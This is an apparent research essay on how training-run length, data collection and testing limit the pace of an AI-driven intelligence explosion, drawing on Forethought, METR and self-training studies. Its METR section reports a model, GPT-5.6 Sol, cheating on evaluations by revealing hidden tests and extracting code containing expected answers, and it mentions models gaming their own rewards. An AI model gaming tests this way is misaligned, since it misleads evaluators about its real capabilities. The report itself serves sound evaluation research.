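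The six-day figure assumes that a run's length shrinks in proportion to its computation, which stops being true near the latency limit. A run with a sixteenth of the computation uses about a quarter of the data and trains a model a quarter of the size. The minimum number of steps only halves, and the smaller model usually has somewhat fewer layers. Using Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate of how the number of layers grows with model size, the shortest possible run becomes about a third as long, rather than a sixteenth.

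In Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether this trade-off would prevent runaway progress. He estimates that, ignoring training time, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or above ten. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the developer must also halve the training time, which takes one more doubling of efficiency. With six doublings needed instead of five, the explosion takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, two are now needed, and by the standard growth equation the explosion takes about 70% longer.

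Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of a more sudden case. In it, an AI that can do all AI research has just finished a 100-day training run of 10^29 FLOP, and algorithms are improving about ten times faster than in early 2025. Half the computing power then goes to finding better algorithms and half to continued training. The model calculates how long capability would take to become infinite.

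| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months with no retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days and about twice as long if it lasts 30. This is much more than the 20% from the earlier calculation because that calculation assumes companies gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up, while in the spreadsheet full automation arrives when runs are still long. The spreadsheet's assumption is more realistic the more suddenly AI takes over the research.

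The spreadsheet makes the optimistic assumption that the developer can keep training the existing model, so the first 100 days of training are never lost. A developer who started from scratch would have to repeat the whole run for every generation. On the other hand, the 20% estimate assumes that research and training take turns, when in practice they overlap. The intervals of one or two months between Anthropic's internal models suggest that they overlap a good deal.

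Davidson also assumes that training can spread over enough chips, and says retraining could slow an explosion much more if it can't. On Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline figures, a 100-day run of 10^29 FLOP is about four times over the efficient limit. Halving both the computation and the duration doubles the excess. Even with unlimited chips, latency would stop the halving at about ten hours. That figure is very rough. If the latency limit is off by a factor of ten, the shortest run could be one hour or four days.

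In Davidson's scheme, the whole cycle would be running about 240 times faster by the time training took ten hours. Latency would therefore matter only late in an intelligence explosion, while idle chips could slow it from the beginning. Once training runs stopped getting shorter, their length would set a minimum time for each cycle, like the minimum Ord expects for generation times.

### Speed records for small models

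Training a small model to a fixed standard has become much faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, hobbyists race to train a small language model to a set loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the starting time at 45 minutes, using code that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in early 2024. The record was down to three minutes by January 2025 and two minutes and 20 seconds later that year. An AI-written summary that lzwjava posted in *NanoGPT Speedrun* puts it below 90 seconds, but that is weak evidence.

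Karpathy has also measured how long it takes to match GPT-2. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he says OpenAI's original run in 2019 took 168 hours on 32 Google chips and cost about $43,000. By January 2026 he could beat GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73. An example run in the instructions hosted by Mintlify took 10,949 seconds for 16,704 steps, or about 0.66 seconds per step. For a model with around 25 layers, the latency formula would allow all those steps in about 15 seconds, so far more chips could in principle make small runs like this one much shorter.

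Cutting the number of steps can be harder. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts steps instead of seconds. They could change little except the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights), the starting weights and some settings. In about 10,000 training runs, which used about 14,000 chip-hours, they lowered the record from the best human result of 2,990 steps to 2,930, an improvement of only 2%. At about 1.4 chip-hours per run, it would take half a million repeats of the improved run to save as many chip-hours as the search used. The search is worthwhile only if its findings also help with larger models.

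Anthropic runs a related test on each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

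Anthropic warns in a footnote that the factor depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup. The rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that Claude has become better at optimising code. Expert engineers have already spent years working on a frontier company's training code, so the same skill would probably speed it up far less.

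Neither test measures how long a new frontier capability takes to develop. In both, somebody has already built a model that meets the standard, so everyone knows it is possible and roughly how to do it. Like AlphaGo Zero's few days of training, the speedrun's two minutes and 20 seconds also exclude the earlier work, which took well over a year for the speedrun.

Gundlach points out in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the speedrun also misses effects that depend on scale and suffers from benchmark hacking. Scale was also a problem in an Anthropic project where Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23%. But the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

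### Adding a capability without a full run

Davidson's estimates exclude gains from better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model. He says that if these gains were large enough, they could allow a very fast intelligence explosion without any new training from scratch. How much each method could achieve depends on what it can change.

Tools and scaffolds are quick to change. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations can do them correctly within minutes if it is given a calculator, and a search tool gives it facts from after its training. The gain depends on how good the tool is, and on whether the model knows when to use it and can tell when the output is wrong. If no suitable tool exists, the time needed to build one counts towards development time.

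A model can also learn within a conversation. If a user gives it the manual for an unfamiliar programming language, it may write working programs in that language as soon as it has read it. Its weights stay the same, so the skill is gone in the next conversation unless the model reads the manual again. Saved notes help, but the model has to read them too, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Learning this way works well for facts and procedures that fit on a page, but less well for skills that people acquire through thousands of attempts and can't fully put into words.

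Post-training makes a skill permanent by changing the weights. It starts from a finished model, so it usually needs fewer steps than pre-training, but those steps can be slow. Reinforcement learning can't use an attempt until the model has finished it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took about two hours to track down a fault that would normally have taken a person two to three days. If training on such tasks needs 100 rounds of attempts, each building on the last, it takes at least 200 hours, or more than eight days, even if thousands of attempts run in parallel. If each attempt lasts a week, 100 rounds would take almost two years.

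Developers can start new attempts before the old ones have finished, which keeps the chips busy, but those attempts come from an older version of the model. Running the model faster shortens the attempts, except when they have to wait for something else, such as a long experiment. Reinforcement learning also requires the skill to appear in at least some attempts.

In continual learning, the model would keep updating its weights while it works. A small update could take minutes, but larger gains would take longer because a model that has already had so much training needs a great deal more to improve substantially. Davidson's spreadsheet treats retraining this way and assumes that half of a frontier company's training compute goes to it. After 60 days the model has had the equivalent of 1.6 times its original training, after 100 days 2.5 times, and after 200 days 13 times. New training can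 also damage old skills, so the developer has to keep training and testing those as well.

Updating the weights also doesn't change the model's basic design. Further training could not have turned an existing LSTM into a Transformer, and a model that is too large for its data doesn't shrink when it is trained on more data. An AI system that discovered a better design could use the old model to produce training text for the new one, which might shorten the run, but it would still have to train the new model step by step.

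## Data that a system can generate and data it must collect

In the hypothetical 100-day cycle, the developer already had the data. Getting data can take anywhere from seconds to decades, depending on the source.

A system can generate data fastest from exact rules. A program that contains the rules of chess can produce legal games and work out who won each one, and running a piece of code shows what it prints. Generating this data takes only computing time, so twice as many chips produce twice as much per hour.

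Data that a model writes and a checker filters take slightly longer to produce. The model attempts a proof or a program, and a proof checker or a set of tests rejects the failures. If one attempt in a thousand passes, each usable example takes an average of a thousand attempts. Somebody has to write the tasks and the checker first, which can take days.

Recordings of human experts accumulate at human speed, but many experts can record at once. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), a few months of recording could be enough. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in one job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI systems would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Even with this high throughput, the latency is still four months, which is longer than the whole hypothetical cycle.

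The data that take longest to collect come from events that haven't happened yet. Nobody can record how patients are doing ten years after a treatment until ten years have passed. Following more patients makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the wait.

### Nine hours of chess

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, is the best example of fast learning from generated data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After four hours it played chess better than Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 computer championship. After nine hours training ended, and AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. With almost the same settings, the method took less than two hours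 to overtake the champion program at shogi (Japanese chess).

The system played 44 million games in those nine hours, or nearly 1,400 every second. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play them and another 64 to train the network. Playing as many games would have taken a single chip about five years, and two people playing one-hour games without a break 5,000 years.

This was possible because chess has exact rules. AlphaZero could use them to calculate the position after any move, without a physical board or a human opponent. In training, it ran 800 simulations before choosing each move, which took about 40 milliseconds. The rules also determine when a game is over and who has won, so AlphaZero could score every game correctly without outside data. Simulated games follow the same rules as real ones, so what it learned in simulation also applied to real games.

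A program can learn without built-in rules if its environment responds to each move quickly and correctly. DeepMind's later MuZero learned how moves change the position, and it played about as well. But it still practised in a simulator that enforced the rules and determined the winner.

Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions, because software can verify a fully written-out proof without human judgement. Many programming tasks also qualify, such as making code faster without changing its output. Neither field has an equivalent of self-play in chess, where the learner plays a copy of itself and so always faces an opponent of the right difficulty.

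Robotics simulators only approximate friction, soft materials and worn parts, so a robot may learn a movement that works only in the simulator. No good simulator exists for managing a company. AI research falls in between. A computer can run the whole experiment and measure the prediction error exactly, but each trial may occupy thousands of chips for days.

In a case study of self-driving cars, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that development followed a path similar to AlphaZero's self-play but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints limited how quickly each round could go. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cited the study in July 2026.

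### How many trials, and how long each one takes

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from each example or trial. If one system needs a million trials to acquire a skill and another needs a hundred, the second is 10,000 times as sample efficient. The time saved depends on how long each trial takes.

| Trials needed | Length of one trial | One at a time | 1,000 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
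| 1,000,000 | 1 second | 11.6 days | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 1 second | 100 seconds | 1 second |
| 1,000,000 | 1 month | 83,000 years | 83 years |
| 100 | 1 month | 8.3 years | 1 month |

A developer with enough chips can tolerate very poor sample efficiency when a trial takes a second, as DeepMind did with its 44 million games. The same inefficiency makes a skill unreachable in practice if each trial takes a month.

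The last column assumes that no trial depends on the result of another. If the hundred month-long trials have to run in ten rounds, each planned from the results of the previous one, they take ten months even with unlimited equipment. Better learning can reduce the number of rounds, but even a single round takes a month.

Current AI systems are far less sample efficient than people. Forethought estimates that language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more. This comparison slightly overstates the teenager's efficiency because it leaves out the 16 or 17 years already spent learning how objects move and how people behave. A pre-trained model also draws on earlier learning when it picks up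 a new format from three examples in a prompt.

It isn't clear that the gap is closing quickly. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites two analysts, Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the recent gain in training efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms. Forethought is much more optimistic about the future but also says it is unclear how much sample efficiency has improved so far.

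### Training on a model's own output

If examples are scarce, a developer could let the model write more, but without a check on quality this makes the model worse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a fair die that never lands on 2 in ten rolls. A new die weighted to match those rolls would never land on 2, however many times somebody rolled it. In ten rolls of a fair die, the chance that at least one number is missing is about 73%. A model that trains on its own text loses unusual words, facts and styles in the same way. Researchers call this model collapse.

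*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) measured this in four small coding models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. The table shows the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on two benchmarks of short programming problems.

| Filter on the model's own programs | HumanEval+ after five rounds | MBPP+ after five rounds |
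|---|---|---|
| Score before any self-training | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| No filter | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Keep programs that compile | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Keep programs the model rates highest | 12.2% | 7.1% |

All four models ended below their starting scores with every filter. The reason is easy to see in the mathematics. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the model writes program *c*, and *r*(*c*) the probability that the filter accepts it. The next round's training data then follow

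*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the overall share of programs that the filter accepts. If *r* is the same for every program the model is likely to write, it cancels out and *q* equals *p*. The model then trains on an unfiltered copy of its own habits, faults included. Song and colleagues prove that a model reviewing its own work ends up here once it gives all its likely output the same rating. In their clearest case, the model's ratings of its programs rose while fewer of its answers were correct.

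The paper concludes that stable self-training needs verification from outside the model. That is probably right, but the experiments support it only weakly, because self-review preserved more of the HumanEval+ score than the external filters did in three of the four models. None of the external filters in the main comparison tested whether a program did its job, and a filter can only preserve the qualities it tests for. In the fifth round, 90% of the programs selected by the compile check ran, compared with a third of those selected without a filter, but the model's skill still collapsed.

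Keeping the original data also helps prevent collapse. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises work from 2024 in which models avoided collapse when synthetic data was added to real data instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes theoretical work in which the share of real data has to stay above a negligible level. In the die example, keeping the original rolls means the 2 can't be lost. But old data only preserves what the model could already learn from it.

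### When a machine supplies the answer

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, got better results by letting an interpreter correct the model. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote short programs in the language Lua and predicted each program's output four times. If any of the four predictions was wrong, Schröder added the program and the interpreter's correct answer to a pool of training data. The pool grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100, and in each round Schröder trained a fresh copy of the original model on the whole pool. On a new exam of 2,340 programs, average accuracy over four repetitions rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and finally 16.7%.

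Unlike reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, this method could teach the model from problems it never solved, because the interpreter produced the answers. Few subjects allow this, because for most useful tasks a machine can at best grade an attempt. For example, an interpreter can show what a program prints, but it can't write a program that a customer needs.

Schröder's result is also weaker evidence for recursion than it looks. When the original model proposed all 2,100 programs and trained on them once, accuracy reached 14.6%, so three quarters of the gain did not depend on an improved model choosing the problems. The remaining 2.1 points were statistically inconclusive. The same approach produced no gain on tasks in larger code repositories or for a 27-billion-parameter agent, though Schröder tested only a few configurations of each.

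Other self-training loops often stop improving. *SPELL* (2025) notes that when several models train one another, gains often level off after a limited number of rounds. One explanation cited in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) is that the model setting the problems learns to game its own reward. Another is that the loop runs out of things to learn, and further training mostly teaches the model to imitate itself. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), models improved at conversation without any training data. But where no program can verify the answers, the quality of the judge limits how good the models can get.

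When a model trains in a loop on data it labels itself, how often it relabels that data can affect its accuracy. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026), a speech model repeatedly labelled its own training data. With 50 passes through the data between relabellings, its accuracy score in one test fell from about 0.45 to 0.24, because it had learned its own mistakes too thoroughly. Ten passes gave the most reliable results. A developer who wants to shorten this loop has to find settings like these by trial and error, which takes repeated experiments.

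### Building places to practise

Much of the work on data now goes into building training environments, which Transformer compares to video games for AI models. An environment might contain a broken piece of software, the tools for repairing it and a program that scores the repair. Once the environment is built, thousands of copies of a model can practise in it at machine speed.

Building the environment is slower. According to Reed, an engineer at Mechanize, a company that sells such environments, spends about a week on each one to fix a single weakness in a frontier model. Hiring more engineers wouldn't shorten that week for a newly discovered weakness. AI systems doing this work could probably cut it to hours for software tasks, where the task, the tools and the scoring program are all code. Patel has roughly this in mind when he forecasts tens of thousands of times more environments.

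Other subjects need people who can recognise good work. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several frontier companies, told Transformer that expertise is the main bottleneck. His company needs specialists in attacking models through hidden instructions, and the supply of good ones is limited. He says recordings of experts at work are still too unstructured for current methods, and that anyone who rushes will "just produce slop".

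Transformer reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and that by some guesses they use about 20% of their computing power to generate data. More spending lets them hire more experts, but it can't make an environment useful if its score rewards the wrong thing.

### Forethought's case that data only slow an explosion

Forethought distinguishes between shortages in the quantity, quality and coverage of data. Coverage is lacking when the existing data contain no examples of a skill. Forethought expects quantity to be a minor problem. Better software, by definition, reaches the same ability with less computation and less data, so a software intelligence explosion wouldn't need ever more text. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

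Improving the quality of data is harder. So far, developers have done this mostly by drawing on people. They filter human writing, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build environments from human-made software. Once AI systems surpass the best experts, they will have to construct better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks they can, because a difficult problem is often easier to set and check than to solve, and because a model can use long reasoning to produce an example that its successor then learns to produce quickly. Forethought expects progress to be slower once systems surpass the best experts. But data in many areas are already close to that level, and it reasons that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

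Forethought argues that today's models can do AI research partly because people have written millions of tutorials, answers and programs about the Transformer and related methods. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such material exists, and the system may understand its own invention less well than the method it replaced. Forethought calls this loss the paradigm tax.

A model with poor sample efficiency can't learn much from one paper about the new method. The AI system would have to generate many varied examples of the method in use, or get better at learning from a few. Both take time and computing power. It could also avoid methods that are too unfamiliar, but then it would miss some of the best ones.

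Forethought argues that data problems would delay an explosion but not end the acceleration. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat beyond it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If poor data make each stage take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half, so the second is still four times as fast. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

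The argument depends on the delay being proportional to the length of the stage. The table below adds two stages to the example and compares the proportional delay with a fixed delay of three months, such as the time needed to record experts.

| Stage (illustrative) | No shortage of data | Every stage takes 50% longer | Every stage takes 3 months longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |
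| Second | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.38 | 3.25 |
| Fourth | 0.06 | 0.09 | 3.06 |

As with friction inside laboratories, a delay in obtaining data sets a minimum development time only if it is fixed, rather than proportional to the time the other work takes. A proportional delay is plausible for data that AI systems generate themselves, since better software also generates data faster. A fixed delay is more realistic when people or outside events supply the data.

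The delay could also grow from stage to stage. Forethought describes the paradigm tax in two ways that don't quite match. In its summary, every new method brings the same tax, while in the fuller argument the tax ends once AI systems can learn from few examples. Progress accelerates in both versions. It might not if each method built on an earlier one that the system had only half mastered, and the accumulating gaps in understanding slowed each stage by a larger factor. If each stage would otherwise take a quarter as long as the last, that factor could nearly quadruple every time and the stages would still get shorter. If each stage would otherwise take 80% as long, the stages would get longer if the factor grew by more than 25% each time.

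The order of events is another weak point. Forethought expects the explosion to produce sample-efficient learning, but a reader of the article suggests that an explosion may need such learning first. Judging which research ideas are promising requires experience, and there is never much of it at a fast-moving frontier. Forethought answers that AI systems can compensate by being numerous and fast, while people keep doing the work for which data are scarce. That is a reasonable account of the early stages, but it means that part of the research still moves at human speed.

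### Reed's objection and what it assumes

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues in an essay that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the available text describes the work without recording it. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Coding is an exception because the text of a program is the work itself. For other jobs, he argues, multiplying sample efficiency by a thousand achieves nothing if there is no relevant data.

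That essay mostly grants that AI could automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. Reed went further in speaking to Transformer, saying that a lack of data would slow the explosion itself. AI research includes judging ideas, coordinating dozens of projects, running huge computing clusters and producing chips, and much of the knowledge behind these skills exists only in people's heads. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and such setbacks would add up to several years.

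The example is weaker than it seems, because a software intelligence explosion uses a fixed stock of chips and wouldn't need TSMC's skills. For software research, AI companies own the code, the records of past experiments and the discussions that led to them, and each new experiment adds more data. This fits METR's finding of no significant data bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year.

Reed's point is stronger for research judgement. A company may have records of millions of small coding decisions but of only a few dozen decisions about which large training run to attempt, and it took months to find out whether each of those was right. Forethought doesn't dispute this, and says that data problems might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Reed and Forethought disagree mainly about what happens once AI systems match human researchers.

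Much then depends on what counts as relevant data. A new employee who has never seen the company's records still becomes useful within weeks, because experience from elsewhere carries over. Forethought thinks AI will probably do the same. It acknowledges that a network trained on chess can't play Go, but notes that AlphaZero's learning method worked for both. If AI systems found a method for learning quickly from coding and mathematics, and it then worked on unfamiliar games and specialised accounting software, it would probably work on physical jobs too.

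This assumes that digital tasks differ from one another as much as they differ from physical work. Reed replies that nobody can tell which learning method is best for real work without testing the methods on a wide range of it. A small sample might be enough to compare two methods, which would support Forethought's view, but the sample still has to come from outside the data centre, and some of its results will take months.

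Companies may also refuse to hand over data that sets them apart from competitors. Forethought thinks AI companies could pay them enough to sell, but gives an example in which they couldn't. Three companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third company could claim $4 of that because everyone else would depend on it. So each company has a reason to wait for the others to sell. Forethought still guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion, though this depends as much on agreements to sell data as on algorithms.

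### What a perfect learner would have to wait for

An AI system that drew every conclusion its data supported would need no practice games to play chess perfectly, only enough computation to work out the consequences of the rules. It might learn a job from one recording. It could probably also make many discoveries that people have missed in existing records, because no person has read all of them together.

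If two explanations fit every observation so far, even a perfect learner can't tell which one is true. Suppose that 1,000 explanations remain for why a treatment fails, and that each test gives a yes or a no. No test is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining explanations, so the system needs ten tests to be sure of finding the right one. If each test takes a month, all ten take ten months when each depends on the last result, but only one month when the system can plan them in advance and run them together.

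Observing rare events takes many subjects as well as time. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, about 30,000 people have to take it before there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A system with a good enough model of the biology might predict the harm from the drug's structure, but only if earlier observations had revealed the mechanism.

Some facts don't exist until people act. Reed argues that nobody can simulate a market accurately from inside a data centre, because buyers reveal what they want only when they have something to choose. Similarly, an opponent in a war changes tactics after seeing a new drone. A perfect learner could forecast both well, but it would have to put the product on sale or deploy the drone to find out whether its forecasts were right. Because people also respond to what AI systems do, some of these facts would go out of date soon after the system learned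 them.

The longest waits are in medicine. Transformer gives the example of anti-ageing drugs, which might take 60 years to prove effective. A perfect learner could look for a shortcut, such as a substance in the blood that changes within months and predicts how long a person will live. It could find that connection in an afternoon if old medical records already contain it, but if nobody ever measured the right substance, the learner would have to start measuring it now.

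## Testing whether a new capability is real

Testing is the last step of the development cycle, but its results guide all the other steps. An AI system that rewrites its own training code has to test whether each rewrite helped, or it will keep harmful changes as readily as useful ones.

Suppose a system proposes 100 changes to itself, of which ten would help. A test accepts 80% of the helpful changes but also 20% of the others, so the system adopts eight changes that help and 18 that don't. With a better test that accepts only 1% of the unhelpful changes, it adopts the same eight and about one that doesn't help. The proposals are equally good in both cases, but the system could easily get worse with the first test.

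A computer can run some tests within seconds, such as checking a proof or timing a piece of code. Other tests need an expert, who may take days to decide whether a research paper contains anything new. A developer can't be sure that its AI system is good at choosing research directions until the research has succeeded or failed, which may take years.

A quick check can also miss problems that a slow one would catch. For example, maintainers would still often reject the AI-written code that passed its tests.

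### How many trials reliability takes

A system that succeeds once may still fail often. If it fails a fraction *p* of the time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total.

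Good systems can also fail such a test by bad luck. A system that fails once in 10,000 attempts is ten times more reliable than it needs to be, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials.

Running 3,000 trials at once on 3,000 copies of the system takes as long as a single trial. That is a minute if each trial takes a minute, but 16 hours, and five and a half years of total machine time, if each takes 16 hours. Adding more copies can't shorten the test further, and the developer has to repeat it after fixing any fault it reveals.

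Small gains are hard to detect for a similar reason. Suppose the old version of a system solves 50% of tasks and the new one 55%. With 100 separate tasks for each version, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about seven points, which is larger than the gain. The developer needs about 1,600 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, and about 39,000 if the gain is only one point. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, but detecting a gain half as large still takes about four times as many tasks.

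Very short development loops will often produce smaller gains, which take more trials to confirm. If a developer splits one improvement into ten equal parts, confirming each part takes about 100 times as many trials as confirming the whole. The developer could test all ten together, but then a harmful change could go unnoticed among the helpful ones.

### Where METR's tasks run out

To measure time horizons, METR gives a model a large set of computer tasks that people have also attempted. The average time of the people who succeeded at a task serves as its length. METR then fits a curve to the model's success rate at different lengths, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve has the form

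success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported 80% time horizons roughly a fifth as long as the 50% ones, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours, a 99% horizon of under five minutes and a 99.9% horizon of about 19 seconds. The curve may not hold so far from the data, but it shows that a model with a long 50% horizon may be reliable only on much shorter tasks.

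Nobody can check the 99% figure with the current tasks. METR (2026) estimates that checking it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, as the 3/*n* rule also implies. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to solve, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

METR has far fewer long tasks than that. In January 2026, METR (2026) went from 14 to 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours. Soon afterwards, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already solved most of it. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Even if a model solved all five, its true failure rate on such tasks could plausibly be as high as 45%.

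The estimates for the best models are correspondingly imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it scored cheating. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

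| How METR scores attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

None of these rules for scoring cheating is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding it removes all the data for several long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

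METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That seems reasonable, but tests are meant to spot models that depart from the trend, and the trend is least useful for that.

### Longer tasks and real work

In November 2026, METR published results from a new collection of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title indicates that longer tasks have not solved the measurement problem. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the update, METR added more open-ended tasks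 and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that the trend in METR's older measurements is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The analysis allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data aren't enough to determine whether it did.

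*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI systems as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model's time horizon doubles several times in quick succession, part of the reason could be that it was passing through the range where difficulty barely rises.

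Records from inside AI companies give much shorter time horizons than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released on tasks their own staff gave to AI systems. He calculates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, 33 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates, and about nine minutes at Google, 41 times shorter. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to account for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

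Part of the gap arises because METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The rest may come from differences between METR's tasks and real work, which METR itself has listed and Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. The tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other people or AI systems, seldom limit resources and rarely punish a single mistake.

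Naam takes the short horizons as evidence against an imminent explosion. They are at least evidence that benchmarks aren't a sufficient test. A developer who wants a system for real research also has to try it on real research, where mistakes take longer to find.

### Two papers that their own authors graded

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised a test they call a shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the main question of a good research paper that is not yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's work.

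The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training examples. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 for its own computation and additional chips for experiments.

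The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, with little human help beyond a fix for one software bug. But the original authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They objected to the choice of data and to conclusions that the experiments didn't support. For example, one agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal could exist.

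The agents' first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But when small early experiments, usually on artificial or hand-picked data, gave poor results, the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas for less interesting ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

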